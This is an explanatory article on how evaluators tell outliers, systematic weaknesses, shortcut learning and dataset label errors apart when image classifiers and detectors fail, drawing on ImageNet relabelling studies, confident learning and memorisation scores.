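# Telling outliers from systematic weaknesses in the failures of image models

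## Outliers, shortcuts and data flaws

An image model is a program that takes a picture and returns a judgement about it. A classifier names what the picture shows, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". A detector locates objects of a certain kind, such as pedestrians in a street scene. Almost all image models today are deep neural networks, which learn from large collections of example pictures rather than following rules a programmer wrote.

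An image model can appear to fail on a picture for several reasons. The picture may be a rare outlier, it may belong to a group on which the model does badly, or it may lack a misleading cue that the model has come to rely on. Sometimes the model is right and the label is wrong. Evaluators try to tell these cases apart because they need very different repairs. New training pictures, for example, are expensive and don't correct a wrong label.

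### Training, testing and embeddings

Training begins with pictures that people have labelled. The network contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. It makes a prediction for a picture, a formula called the loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. The network receives only pictures and labels, with no explanation of what makes an animal a cow, so any rule that connects the pictures to their labels will lower the loss.

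Developers usually set aside a random part of the pictures as a test set before training, and afterwards count how often the network gets them right. Because the split is random, the test pictures come from the same cameras, places and annotators as the training pictures. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

To test a detector, the evaluator must also compare each box the detector draws with the box an annotator drew. The measure is their intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A common rule counts an IoU of at least 0.5 as a hit. A labelled pedestrian without a hit is a miss, and the miss rate is the share of labelled pedestrians missed.

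An image model's network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. When these numbers are treated as coordinates, similar pictures tend to lie close together. A *vision-language model* learns from pictures and text together and can match pictures to words or describe them. CLIP, the vision-language model used in most research on model failures, places the embeddings of pictures and phrases in the same space, so a photograph of a wet street lies near the phrase "a street in the rain". An evaluator can therefore use CLIP to pick the best-fitting phrase for a picture without further training. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP this way to tag cropped pictures of pedestrians with attributes such as age and clothing colour.

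### A pedestrian under an umbrella

In an invented example, a driver-assistance system's detector runs on a photograph of a rainy crossing. A woman in the photograph holds a large umbrella low against the wind, and it hides her from her head to her shins. The test log lists her as missed.

The picture may be an *outlier*, meaning that it is unlike most others of its class and an evaluator can learn little from its failure about other images. Perhaps a gust has turned the woman's umbrella inside out, a headlight shines through the cloth, and no other picture in the collection looks much like it. If so, the detector should find the next hundred people under umbrellas about as reliably as it finds anyone else. Someone should check that the file is not corrupt, but there is little else to repair.

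The detector may instead be bad at spotting pedestrians under umbrellas. All the test pictures that share a describable property, such as "pedestrians under umbrellas", form a *slice* of the test set. A slice is a *systematic weakness* if the model does markedly worse on it than on average, and does so on new images too. We can test this explanation on photographs from other cities, with other people and other umbrellas, which should show the same raised miss rate. The obvious remedy is to gather more umbrella pictures and train on them.

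The detector may also be missing people because their legs are hidden, not because they carry umbrellas. If it learned to find people by their legs, which were visible in most of its training pictures, it will find a woman who holds her umbrella high but miss a man without an umbrella who stands behind a parked car. Adding umbrella pictures with visible legs would not fix this, because the training set needs people with hidden legs, whatever hides them.

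Measurements on real detectors make it plausible that they rely on legs. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians whose joints annotators had marked as visible or hidden. The miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when a lower-body joint was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. This does not prove that the detectors rely on legs, because people whose ankles are hidden often stand behind cars, which hide other parts of the body too.

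Finally, the detector may have found the woman. Suppose its box fits her body and measures 60 by 180 pixels, while the annotator drew a box of 130 by 200 pixels around both her and the umbrella. Even if the small box lies inside the large one, the IoU is 10,800 divided by 26,000, about 0.42, and the evaluation software records a miss. This miss comes from a *data flaw*, a defect in the dataset. Other data flaws are wrong labels, missing second labels, overlapping class definitions and duplicate images. Redrawing the annotator's box will remove this miss, but the badly drawn box gives no information about how the detector will handle other people.

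Such flaws are common enough to matter. Researchers sorted 402 false alarms from a then leading pedestrian detector by hand for *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), and annotation errors were one of the three main groups, along with badly placed boxes and confusions with the background. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) lists 150 pictures for which no annotator chose the official label, out of 10,000 checked from ImageNet, the photo collection behind much classifier research.

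### Shortcut learning

A detector that relies on visible legs would be following a *shortcut*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gave the problem this name and defined a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. The paper grouped together failures that researchers had until then discussed separately, for instance as dataset bias or as the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces.

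To illustrate shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and corner, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape.

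At least three rules fit those training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. An i.i.d. test cannot separate the three, however large it is, because all of them give the right answer on every picture in it. Pictures with shapes of random size would expose the pixel-counting rule, and pictures with shapes in random places would expose the position rule. In *Shortcuts*, an article for a general audience in The Gradient, Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis stressed that nothing in the set-up gives the network a reason to share our preference for shape. A convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut, because it applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture.

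Geirhos and colleagues rank decision rules by how well they generalize. Some rules fail even on the training pictures. Overfitted rules work only on those pictures. A shortcut also works on the usual test set but fails on pictures from a different distribution, where the intended rule still works.

Real cases include networks that recognise cows on grassland but fail on a cow at the beach. A pneumonia classifier did well on X-ray scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

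Grass and metal tokens are clearly irrelevant to the task. Legs are a harder case, because they are part of a pedestrian and a good detector should use them. Geirhos and colleagues found the same difficulty with texture. Skin texture is a good clue to elephants, but a standard network classifies a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant because it treats that one clue as the definition. Similarly, a person whose legs are hidden behind a car is still a pedestrian, so the link "no legs, no pedestrian" may hold in the collected pictures but does not belong to the task. Such a link in the data is called a *spurious correlation*, and a shortcut is a rule that a model learns from it. A model may well encounter the correlation in training without depending on it.

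### Where the categories overlap

The four readings of one picture can overlap. Rarity is the simplest case. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) uses the word "outlier" more narrowly than above, for images that the normal source of the data would never produce, such as a photograph of a dog among handwritten digits. Atypical images, such as an ordinary object from an odd angle, are valid but rare. Formally, outliers have zero probability under that source, while atypical images have a small positive probability. The advice is therefore to filter out the dog but keep the object seen from an odd angle, and perhaps collect more images like it.

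One failure is not enough to tell whether it is an outlier or belongs to a small group of similar failures. Suppose one pedestrian in 2,000 walks behind a low umbrella. A test set of 2,000 pedestrians will contain one such person on average, and more than a third of test sets of that size will contain none. If the detector misses that one person, the miss will look like an outlier. A test set of 200,000 will contain about a hundred such people, and if the detector misses 60 of them when its average miss rate would predict 20, the weakness is hard to overlook. The detector is the same in both cases, but the smaller test set is not enough to show whether the miss was an outlier or part of a systematic weakness.

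Data flaws can also produce a weak slice. If annotators were instructed to include umbrellas in the bounding box, pictures with umbrellas would tend to count as misses, in new data as well as old. Gannamaneni and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested a network trained on a large version of ImageNet on recognising "person" in about 200,000 celebrity portraits. The network was right 94% of the time, but its worst slices all involved hats. Its label scheme treats "person" and "artifact" as mutually exclusive, although a portrait of somebody in a hat fits both. The weakness is systematic by any statistical test, but more portraits with hats are unlikely to fix it because the problem lies in how the two classes are defined.

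A model may also do badly on a slice because of something else that tends to appear in the same images. Photos of umbrellas, for example, often include rain, dusk and reflections. In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) studied the two computer-generated pedestrian figures on which a network did worst in simulated street scenes. The network's IoU on both was roughly 0.16 to 0.20 lower than on the four best figures. When the researchers compared only pedestrians of similar distance, visibility and size, the gap almost disappeared for one figure and grew slightly, to between 0.22 and 0.24, for the other. More training images of the figure whose gap remained could help, but more images of the other would be largely wasted because its low scores came from the situations in which it appeared.

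Shortcuts often arise from how the data was collected. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by sampling. Waterbirds really do spend more time on water than landbirds, so a classifier can rely on the background, and cleaning the dataset would not prevent this. Sampling introduces a correlation when, for instance, a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the pictures of waterbirds. Only correlations introduced by sampling are data flaws. Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the task. A model meant to judge habitat, for example, should use the water.

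A data flaw can be invisible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in pictures. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and recompressed a growing share of the training pictures with their class's setting. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link, but a strong link lowered accuracy on the original test pictures. Weaker links also occur naturally. ImageNet's classes already differ slightly in compression, and in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

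### Why a list of errors does not settle the matter

Collecting all the failures into one slice is a poor way to look for a pattern. The slice has an error rate of 100%, but Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that anyone can build such a set by picking the errors, and that it adds nothing to what the evaluator already knew. Its images may have nothing in common except that the model got them wrong. For example, the slice might contain one outlier, six images with bad labels and forty images of people behind cars.

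A folder of a model's errors leaves out the images it got right, which makes patterns among the errors hard to interpret. Twelve errors on images of umbrellas are a high error rate if the test set contains fifteen such images, but a low one if it contains a thousand. A useful slice, or group of test images, therefore needs a description that does not mention the error, so that it also includes images the model got right. Slice discovery methods are algorithms that try to find slices with high error automatically.

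Shortcuts are harder still, because a model that follows one gives correct answers as long as the cue is present. Suppose 95 of 100 cows in a test set stand on grass. A model that relies on grass will find those 95, so none of them will appear among the failures. The five it misses, on a beach, in a barn or on a road, will look like unrelated oddities, because their common feature is the absence of grass. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that test sets often carry the same spurious correlations as the training data, so average accuracy stays high until the model is used where the cue changes or disappears. A few counterexamples in training do not reliably prevent this, because a large network can memorise them and keep the shortcut for everything else. Even a good description of a weak slice does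 not identify the cue. According to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), methods that look for weak slices are not designed to show which feature the model is using or where it is in the image.

Current vision-language models can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited 175 photographs of ordinary objects to make 452 pictures, each with one essential part removed, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. They asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models were right 94 to 100% of the time on the original photographs but only 40 to 70% of the time on the edited ones, compared with 98% for human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 73 of the edited pictures. Luo and colleagues describe this as a conflict between the picture and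 the model's prior expectation of what such an object has, and they do not call it a shortcut. But it creates the same difficulty for an evaluator, who could not use the original photographs alone to distinguish a model that looks for the handlebar from one that recognises a bicycle and assumes the handlebar is there.

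## Checking whether the label or the dataset is wrong

Evaluators do well to check the label first, because a wrong label makes a correct answer count as a failure, and such failures distort any later search for patterns. Wrong labels are also much more common among a model's failures than in the dataset as a whole. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 pictures from 1,000 classes that researchers commonly use as a test set. People have relabelled the whole set twice since its release. By the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among the images that ResNet-50, a standard network, gets wrong, and to 61% among those that all 66 of Guo's ImageNet-trained classifiers get wrong.

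ResNet-50 fails on about a quarter of the images. Calculated from Guo's percentages, its failure rate is roughly 20% on correctly labelled images and 63% on wrongly labelled ones. A better model makes fewer real mistakes, but it can only match a wrong label by making the same mistake as the annotator. Label errors therefore tend to make up a larger share of the failures as models improve.

### Kinds of flaw

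Some labels are wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) shows an ImageNet picture labeled "pier" that contains a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another picture is labeled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, which to a layperson looks almost identical. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

More often the label is right but incomplete. A photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone, all of which are ImageNet classes, so a model that answers "desk" is marked wrong. ImageNet gives each picture one label, which typically comes from the search query used to find the picture and often does not name the most prominent object.

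Classes can overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "tusker" and "African elephant", but an African elephant with tusks is both. "Laptop" and "notebook" are near-synonyms, a space bar is part of a keyboard, and a cardigan may also be "wool". Other pictures show nothing from the label set. ImageNet has no class for chinchillas, for example, so a model that must choose among the 1,000 classes will get a picture of one wrong.

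Duplicate images can cause failures when the copies have different labels. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found exact copies of 797 validation images in ImageNet's training set, each labeled as a different class from its validation copy. ImageNet's creators had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not across classes. When the researchers deleted the copies and retrained a ResNet-50, its accuracy on the affected validation images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 76.0%. Some of its failures had therefore come from learning the other label for the same picture. About two thirds of the training labels they could check were also acceptable, so many of these images should have had both labels.

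Training and validation images of the same class can also differ in content. Volkov and colleagues list this among ImageNet's known faults. For example, the class "ear" nominally covers ears of grain, but most of its validation images show corn. If the training images showed mostly wheat, a model could learn them perfectly and still do badly on the validation images.

Detection datasets also have missing labels, because annotators must find every object as well as name it. When a detector finds a pedestrian the annotators overlooked, the evaluation software counts a false alarm. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers re-annotate four widely used datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in KITTI's street scenes and 40% in COCO's everyday photographs, but only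 by 5% in Cityscapes and 9% in Pascal VOC. Part of KITTI's increase comes from regions that its creators had marked "don't care".

Many of the overlooked objects are small. Penquitt and colleagues also did a count that included only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class the annotators largely agreed on. In that count, badly drawn boxes, the flaw in the umbrella example, outnumbered missing boxes in three of the four datasets. In KITTI, badly drawn boxes amounted to 5.5% of the original labels, and missing boxes to 2.4%.

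### Confident learning

Few teams can recheck every label by hand, so evaluators use software to find the suspicious ones. One established method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang presented in *Confident Learning* (2019). It needs only the given labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities.

A network can memorise a wrong label in training, so the prediction for each image must come from a network that was not trained on that image. The evaluator splits the images into four parts, called folds, trains a network on three and collects its predictions for the fourth. The evaluator then repeats this with a new network for each of the other folds, so that every image gets a prediction.

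The next step sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for "fox" is the average probability of "fox" over all images with that label. This allows for networks that are habitually more confident about some classes than about others. An image counts as a likely fox if its own probability of "fox" reaches the threshold. If it reaches the thresholds of several classes, the most probable one wins, and if it reaches none, the image drops out of the count. In this invented example the thresholds work out at 0.60 for "fox" and 0.80 for "dog":

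| Image | Given label | Probability of "fox" | Probability of "dog" | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fox | 0.85 | 0.10 | fox |
| 2 | fox | 0.80 | 0.15 | fox |
| 3 | fox | 0.70 | 0.25 | fox |
| 4 | fox | 0.05 | 0.90 | dog |
| 5 | dog | 0.02 | 0.95 | dog |
| 6 | dog | 0.05 | 0.90 | dog |
| 7 | dog | 0.08 | 0.90 | dog |
| 8 | dog | 0.50 | 0.45 | none |

Image 4 is probably a dog with the wrong label. Image 8 remains undecided because the model gives "fox" a higher probability than the image's label, but that probability is below 0.60. An evaluator who flagged every disagreement between label and prediction would have flagged image 8 too.

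The method then counts the images by given label and likely class. Of the images labelled "fox", it counts three as likely foxes and one as a likely dog. Of those labelled "dog", it counts three as likely dogs. It scales the counts for each label to match the total number of images with that label, so the three dogs become four, and estimates that one label in eight is wrong. To choose which image a person should check, it takes the probability of the given label and subtracts the highest probability among the other classes. Image 4 scores −0.85 and image 8 scores −0.05, so the reviewer checks image 4.

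A large count for one pair of classes can reveal that their labels overlap. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet were labeled as the broader class "projectile".

They also proved that the method finds the label errors exactly if the predicted probabilities are not too far off and the chance of a label swap depends only on the true class. The second condition is reasonable when annotators mix up similar classes, for example by labeling a leopard as a jaguar more often than as a bathtub. It is a poor assumption when they mislabel one kind of picture within a class, such as pedestrians under umbrellas. If the training labels contain the same mistake, the network may learn it and confidently predict the wrong label, and the software then flags nothing.

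*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten popular test sets, six of them image collections. Five crowd workers checked each flagged item, or a sample of them in the largest sets. An item counted as mislabelled if fewer than three of the five thought the given label fitted. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items as mislabelled. The resulting label error rates averaged at least 3.3%, and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw's doodles.

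In ImageNet's validation set, the workers rejected 2,916 labels, about 6% of the total. A majority preferred the software's suggestion for 1,428 of these, saw both classes in 597 and saw neither in 293. The workers reached no majority on the rest. The software also wrongly flagged some correct labels on odd pictures, such as a close-up of part of an antique sewing machine and an airplane seen from its own cockpit. Other methods try to separate such rare images from mislabelled ones by how a network learns them during training.

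The 6% is a minimum, because the software had not flagged 89% of the images. Experts therefore reviewed one unflagged image from each class, spending 67 seconds per image compared with the crowd workers' 5. They found fault with 16% of these labels, in more than half of those cases because a second label was also valid. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimated that the true share of label errors in ImageNet is closer to 20%. The flagged images were 2.6 times as likely as the others to have a faulty label, so confident learning is a good way to decide which images to check first, but it doesn't show that the remaining labels are correct.

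### A panel reviews every mistake

When a model makes only a few hundred mistakes, people can review all of them. In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues did this for ViT-3B, a large classifier that matched ImageNet's single label 89.5% of the time. They used 20,000 validation images for which earlier reviewers had listed several acceptable labels where needed. The model appeared to make 676 mistakes even when any listed label counted as correct.

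Five of the researchers formed a panel. For 221 of the 676 images, the model had given an answer that no earlier reviewer had assessed. All five judged each of these, discussed every case on which they disagreed and then voted. The discussions mattered, since one member had often noticed something the others had missed. To decide whether a yellow car was a taxi, for instance, the panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and looked up what its taxis looked like. This round cleared the model of 140 mistakes. The panel then went through the rest, including those that earlier reviewers had confirmed. In the end it judged that in 298 of the 676 cases (44%) the model was right, the answer was unclear or the label was at fault. That left 378 mistakes, which the panel sorted into four categories:

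| Category | Meaning | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The model confused two similar classes | 64.0% | "Sundial" for a wall clock |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary | The picture shows an object outside the label set that resembles the predicted class | 14.3% | "Hamster" for a chinchilla |
| Spurious correlation | The predicted object is absent, or looks nothing like the labelled one | 13.8% | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer |
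| Non-prototypical | The object is an unusual example of its class and resembles another class | 7.9% | "Hamper" for a stove |

The panel called 40.7% of the mistakes major, meaning they would be obviously wrong to anyone who knew the class definitions. In one, the model mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. A typical minor mistake was to confuse a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, which are both large white dog breeds.

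These categories are useful for a first sorting of the failures, but they do not establish causes. Non-prototypical images are close to outliers, and the "spurious correlation" group is a natural place to look for shortcuts, but the panel assigned that category by looking at the pictures and did not test which cue the model had used. For one mistake involving dishwashers, eight of the ten most similar training images showed cluttered dishes with no machine in view, so the model may have learned the label "dishwasher" as the training set used it.

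Vasudevan and colleagues found no pattern in the pairs of classes that the model confused. Most pairs came up only once or twice, and the most frequent came up five times each. Extra data for a handful of classes would therefore probably not fix many errors, but the model could still have a weakness that affects many classes, such as difficulty with poor lighting.

The share of wrongly counted mistakes was also high on a second test set and for a second model. The panel reviewed 100 of ViT-3B's errors on ImageNet-V2, a newer set collected by the same procedure, and overturned 47. The second model, Greedy Soups, gave 198 new answers that needed review, and 92 of them were correct or involved a problematic label. Other researchers have since automated the sorting of mistakes into categories.

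### The re-annotations of 2026

These reviews mostly checked labels that a model's predictions had cast doubt on. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a group at the Czech Technical University in Prague had annotators relabel 31,250 validation images from scratch. The images came from 625 classes, which excluded most wild animals because non-experts find them hard to identify. Volkov and colleagues then extended the relabelling to all 50,000 images and named the result ReImageNet.

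Seven trained annotators labelled the pictures, working on groups of related classes so that nobody had to keep 1,000 definitions in mind. Before labelling a group, an annotator studied its pictures and wrote down what each class contained in practice. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class, for example, included striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. For each picture, one model proposed boxes and another listed its 20 most likely classes, and the annotators could accept, change or ignore these suggestions. They first tried to label every visible object, but the result depended on how hard each person looked, so they settled on labelling the objects that a person notices immediately.

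A test within the project showed why neither people nor models should check labels alone. Kisel and colleagues took images where the annotators had rejected the original label and GPT-4o, a multimodal language model from 2024, disagreed with their replacement. The annotators then reviewed four answers for each image, in random order and without knowing their sources: GPT-4o's, a second model's, the original label and their own earlier one. In about half of the cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to theirs. In many of the others, they kept at least part of their own label and added nothing from GPT-4o. The group has therefore begun a second pass over the full set, in which annotators see suggestions from multimodal models.

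According to ReImageNet, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain no ImageNet class. A third of the images have more than one valid label, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier relabellings, so this share depends heavily on the instructions given to annotators. Guo found that ReImageNet and ReaL, a relabelling from 2020, agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

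The new labels raised some scores much more than others. The table gives the accuracy of five of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, and their ranks among the ten. The last column covers pictures in which the annotators found only one class, and it was not the original label.

| Model | Training | Original labels | New labels | Rank | Accuracy where the original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
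| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 1 → 1 | 35.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet labels | 87.1% | 88.2% | 3 → 5 | 36.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | Pictures with text | 85.8% | 88.4% | 6 → 4 | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 8 → 8 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% | 9 → 9 | 45.7% |

No model moved by more than two places. The results were similar in the earlier study of 625 classes, where GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4% and EVA-02 stayed at about 90%. Some of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, since a model may now name any valid object in a picture. But the last column also shows that the models trained on ImageNet's labels do worst where those labels were wrong. Volkov and colleagues conclude that models which depend less on such training are more sensitive to label quality. All ten models scored below 50% on these pictures,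 so many of the pictures are hard as well as mislabelled, and a real failure often remains after the label is corrected.

Test sets derived from ImageNet also contain wrong labels. To estimate how many there are in ImageNet-V2, Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2 agreed. The models' shared answer contradicted the corrected labels on 4.7% of these images in ImageNet, and the published labels on 11.2% in ImageNet-V2. If the two models are wrong together equally often on both sets, the difference must come from wrong labels, and at least 436 of the 6,801 ImageNet-V2 images on which they agreed are mislabeled.

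That assumption is less reliable for a test set of deliberately difficult images, where two models may well share more mistakes. ImageNet-A is such a set. Its creators kept only pictures that a classifier got wrong, then selected clear ones by hand. The same method gives at least 433 wrong labels there, about 6% of the set. When an annotator labelled a sample of ImageNet-A for Guo without seeing the official labels, about 10% of the official labels proved wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

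ImageNet-Hard contains images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. According to ReImageNet's labels, 32% of the images ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Selecting images that a model gets wrong collects mislabelled images along with hard ones. Of the images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers misclassify, only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object.

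### When the labelling rule is at fault

Many label errors are not random, and they can produce a group of failures that looks just like a systematic weakness, as happened with the hats in the celebrity portraits. Random errors would instead scatter across the test set and lower scores a little everywhere.

An expert relabelled four ImageNet classes from the weasel family and found that more than half of the pictures labelled "weasel" showed other animals, such as minks and ferrets. Almost all of the pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, showed domestic ferrets. GPT-4o recognised only 46% of the weasels by the original labels, which would put the class high on a list of weak slices, but all of them by the expert's labels. The corrections also reversed the ranking of two models. On 159 pictures from the four classes, EVA-02 scored 73.6% and GPT-4o 64.2% with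 the original labels, compared with 80.5% and 84.3% with the new ones.

The way a test selects its questions can have the same effect. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains a given object, used to test whether vision-language models report things that are not there. The questions in one part of POPE are about objects that often appear together with those in the picture. Such objects are more likely to be present but unlabelled. After the correction, there were fewer false "yes" answers in this part, most likely because some of the supposed hallucinations had been correct.

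Wrong labels can create false failures, but they can also hide real ones if a model has learned the annotators' habits. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models on only the validation images whose labels the crowd workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Part of this reversal is expected, because an answer that matches the wrong label cannot also match the corrected one. But random guessing would not have put NASNet first by the wrong labels, so it had evidently picked up regularities in how the annotators erred. The rankings hardly changed on the full test set, because the corrected images made up only about 3% of it.

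An evaluator who tests a suspicious group of failures on new pictures should get at least some of the new labels from people who work from a written definition of the class and have not seen the old labels.

### Re-checking only the failures

When the budget for checking labels is limited, reviewing only the images a model got wrong biases its score upward, because corrections can then add points but not remove them. Suppose a test set of 1,000 images contains 50 wrong labels, and a model scores 900. In 40 of its 100 failures, the model was right and the label was wrong. The other ten wrong labels are among its successes, because the model made the same mistake as the annotator. Reviewing only the failures would raise the score to 940, but the true score is 930.

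Comparisons are unfair when only one model's new answers are reviewed. When Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed the new answers of Greedy Soups, its accuracy rose from 98.1% to 98.6%. A rival without such a review would miss that gain. They acknowledge that they never examined images where every model agreed with a wrong label.

Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests. In discrepancy analysis, they compare a new test with an imperfect older one and use a third test only on patients for whom the two disagree. According to the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, this approach is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates.

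The remedy is to review a random sample of the successes as well, as Northcutt and colleagues did with the images their software had not flagged. In the invented example, a sample of 300 of the 900 successes would contain about three of the ten hidden label errors, and multiplying by three gives an estimate of the total. The estimate is rough because another sample of that size might contain one or six.

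Reviewers should also not know which answer came from the model. Vasudevan's panel could see the model's prediction and its confidence. Penquitt and colleagues measured the effect of such hints by showing a suggested class to some annotators and not to others. For Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO, annotators chose a class more often when it was suggested to them, while in KITTI the effect was weak or absent. A reviewer who sees only the model's failures, with its answers beside them, may therefore accept too many of those answers.

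## Judging a single failure

Suppose a classifier mistakes a bobsled for a snowmobile, and reviewers have confirmed that the label "bobsled" is right. Before searching for similar failures, an evaluator can examine how the model behaves on this one picture. Some measurements come with the prediction, while others require retraining the model, in extreme cases thousands of times.

### Confidence and distance

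A classifier's loss on a picture is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label. For a picture labelled "bobsled", the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01. If the model gives "bobsled" 0.45 and "snowmobile" 0.50, it gets the picture wrong, but the loss is only 0.8 and a slightly different training run might have got it right. A high loss shows that the model's prediction clearly conflicts with the label, but not which of them is wrong. When Guo ranked ImageNet's validation images by the average probability that 66 classifiers gave to the label, 58% of the roughly 1,900 lowest-ranked images were mislabelled.

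Distance from the training pictures in embedding space does not always identify outliers, even though pictures unlike the training set should lie farther away. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, gave networks trained on bird species a mixture of birds and pictures from unrelated collections, and measured how often an unrelated picture scored as more unusual than a bird. When the unrelated pictures were photographs of scenes, ranking by distance was correct only 17% of the time for one network, far worse than guessing, while ranking by its confidence was correct 99% of the time. With textures, distance was slightly better than confidence, at 92% against 89%.

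### Repeating the training

Training involves chance, because the parameters start at random values and the pictures usually arrive in random order. An evaluator can train the same network ten times and count how often it gets the bobsled wrong. If two of the ten runs fail, the error is partly bad luck. If all ten fail, the cause is probably something the runs share, such as the training pictures, the network's design or the label.

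Guo's 66 classifiers differ in design, yet all got the same 1,892 validation images wrong. When Guo gave them eight random crops of each image, only 0.7% of their predictions matched the label. Most of these images are mislabelled. Even where the label is right, we can't infer the cause from the shared failure alone, because all 66 classifiers learned from ImageNet's training images and may have learned the same shortcut.

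Correctly labelled images that most models get wrong are also easier than a raw list of failures suggests. Guo tested 36 other models on the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the classifiers got wrong. These models were 22% accurate overall, but 44% accurate on the 444 images for which both relabellings of ImageNet recorded only the labelled object.

Evaluators can also record whether the network classifies a picture correctly after each epoch, or pass through the training set. The record shows how early the network learns the picture and how often it then misclassifies it after getting it right, which researchers call a forgetting event. Networks tend to learn typical, correctly labelled pictures early. These records exist only for training pictures, so to get one for a failed test picture, an evaluator has to add the picture to the training set and retrain the network from the start.

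One training run is not enough to judge a single failure. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the learning times of the same pictures in runs with different random seeds. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) therefore uses two designs, one in which all runs share the same training pictures and one in which the pictures change too. Comparing the two designs separates the effect of the pictures from the effect of chance.

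### The memorisation score

A network can get a training picture right because it learned from similar pictures, or because it memorised this one. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated how much of each is involved. Their memorisation score compares networks that trained with the picture and networks that trained without it:

score = P(correct answer, trained with the picture) − P(correct answer, trained without it)

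"Correct" here means that the answer matches the given label. Removing one picture at a time and retraining would take millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 pictures. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training pictures. Any given picture was in the training set of about 1,400 networks and missing from that of the other 600, so the same 2,000 networks provided both probabilities for every picture. In this invented example, all four pictures have the label "bobsled":

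| Picture | Correct when trained with it | Correct when trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobsled on an ice track | 99% | 98% | 0.01 |
| Bobsled hanging from a museum ceiling | 95% | 15% | 0.80 |
| Tractor, wrongly labelled | 92% | 1% | 0.91 |
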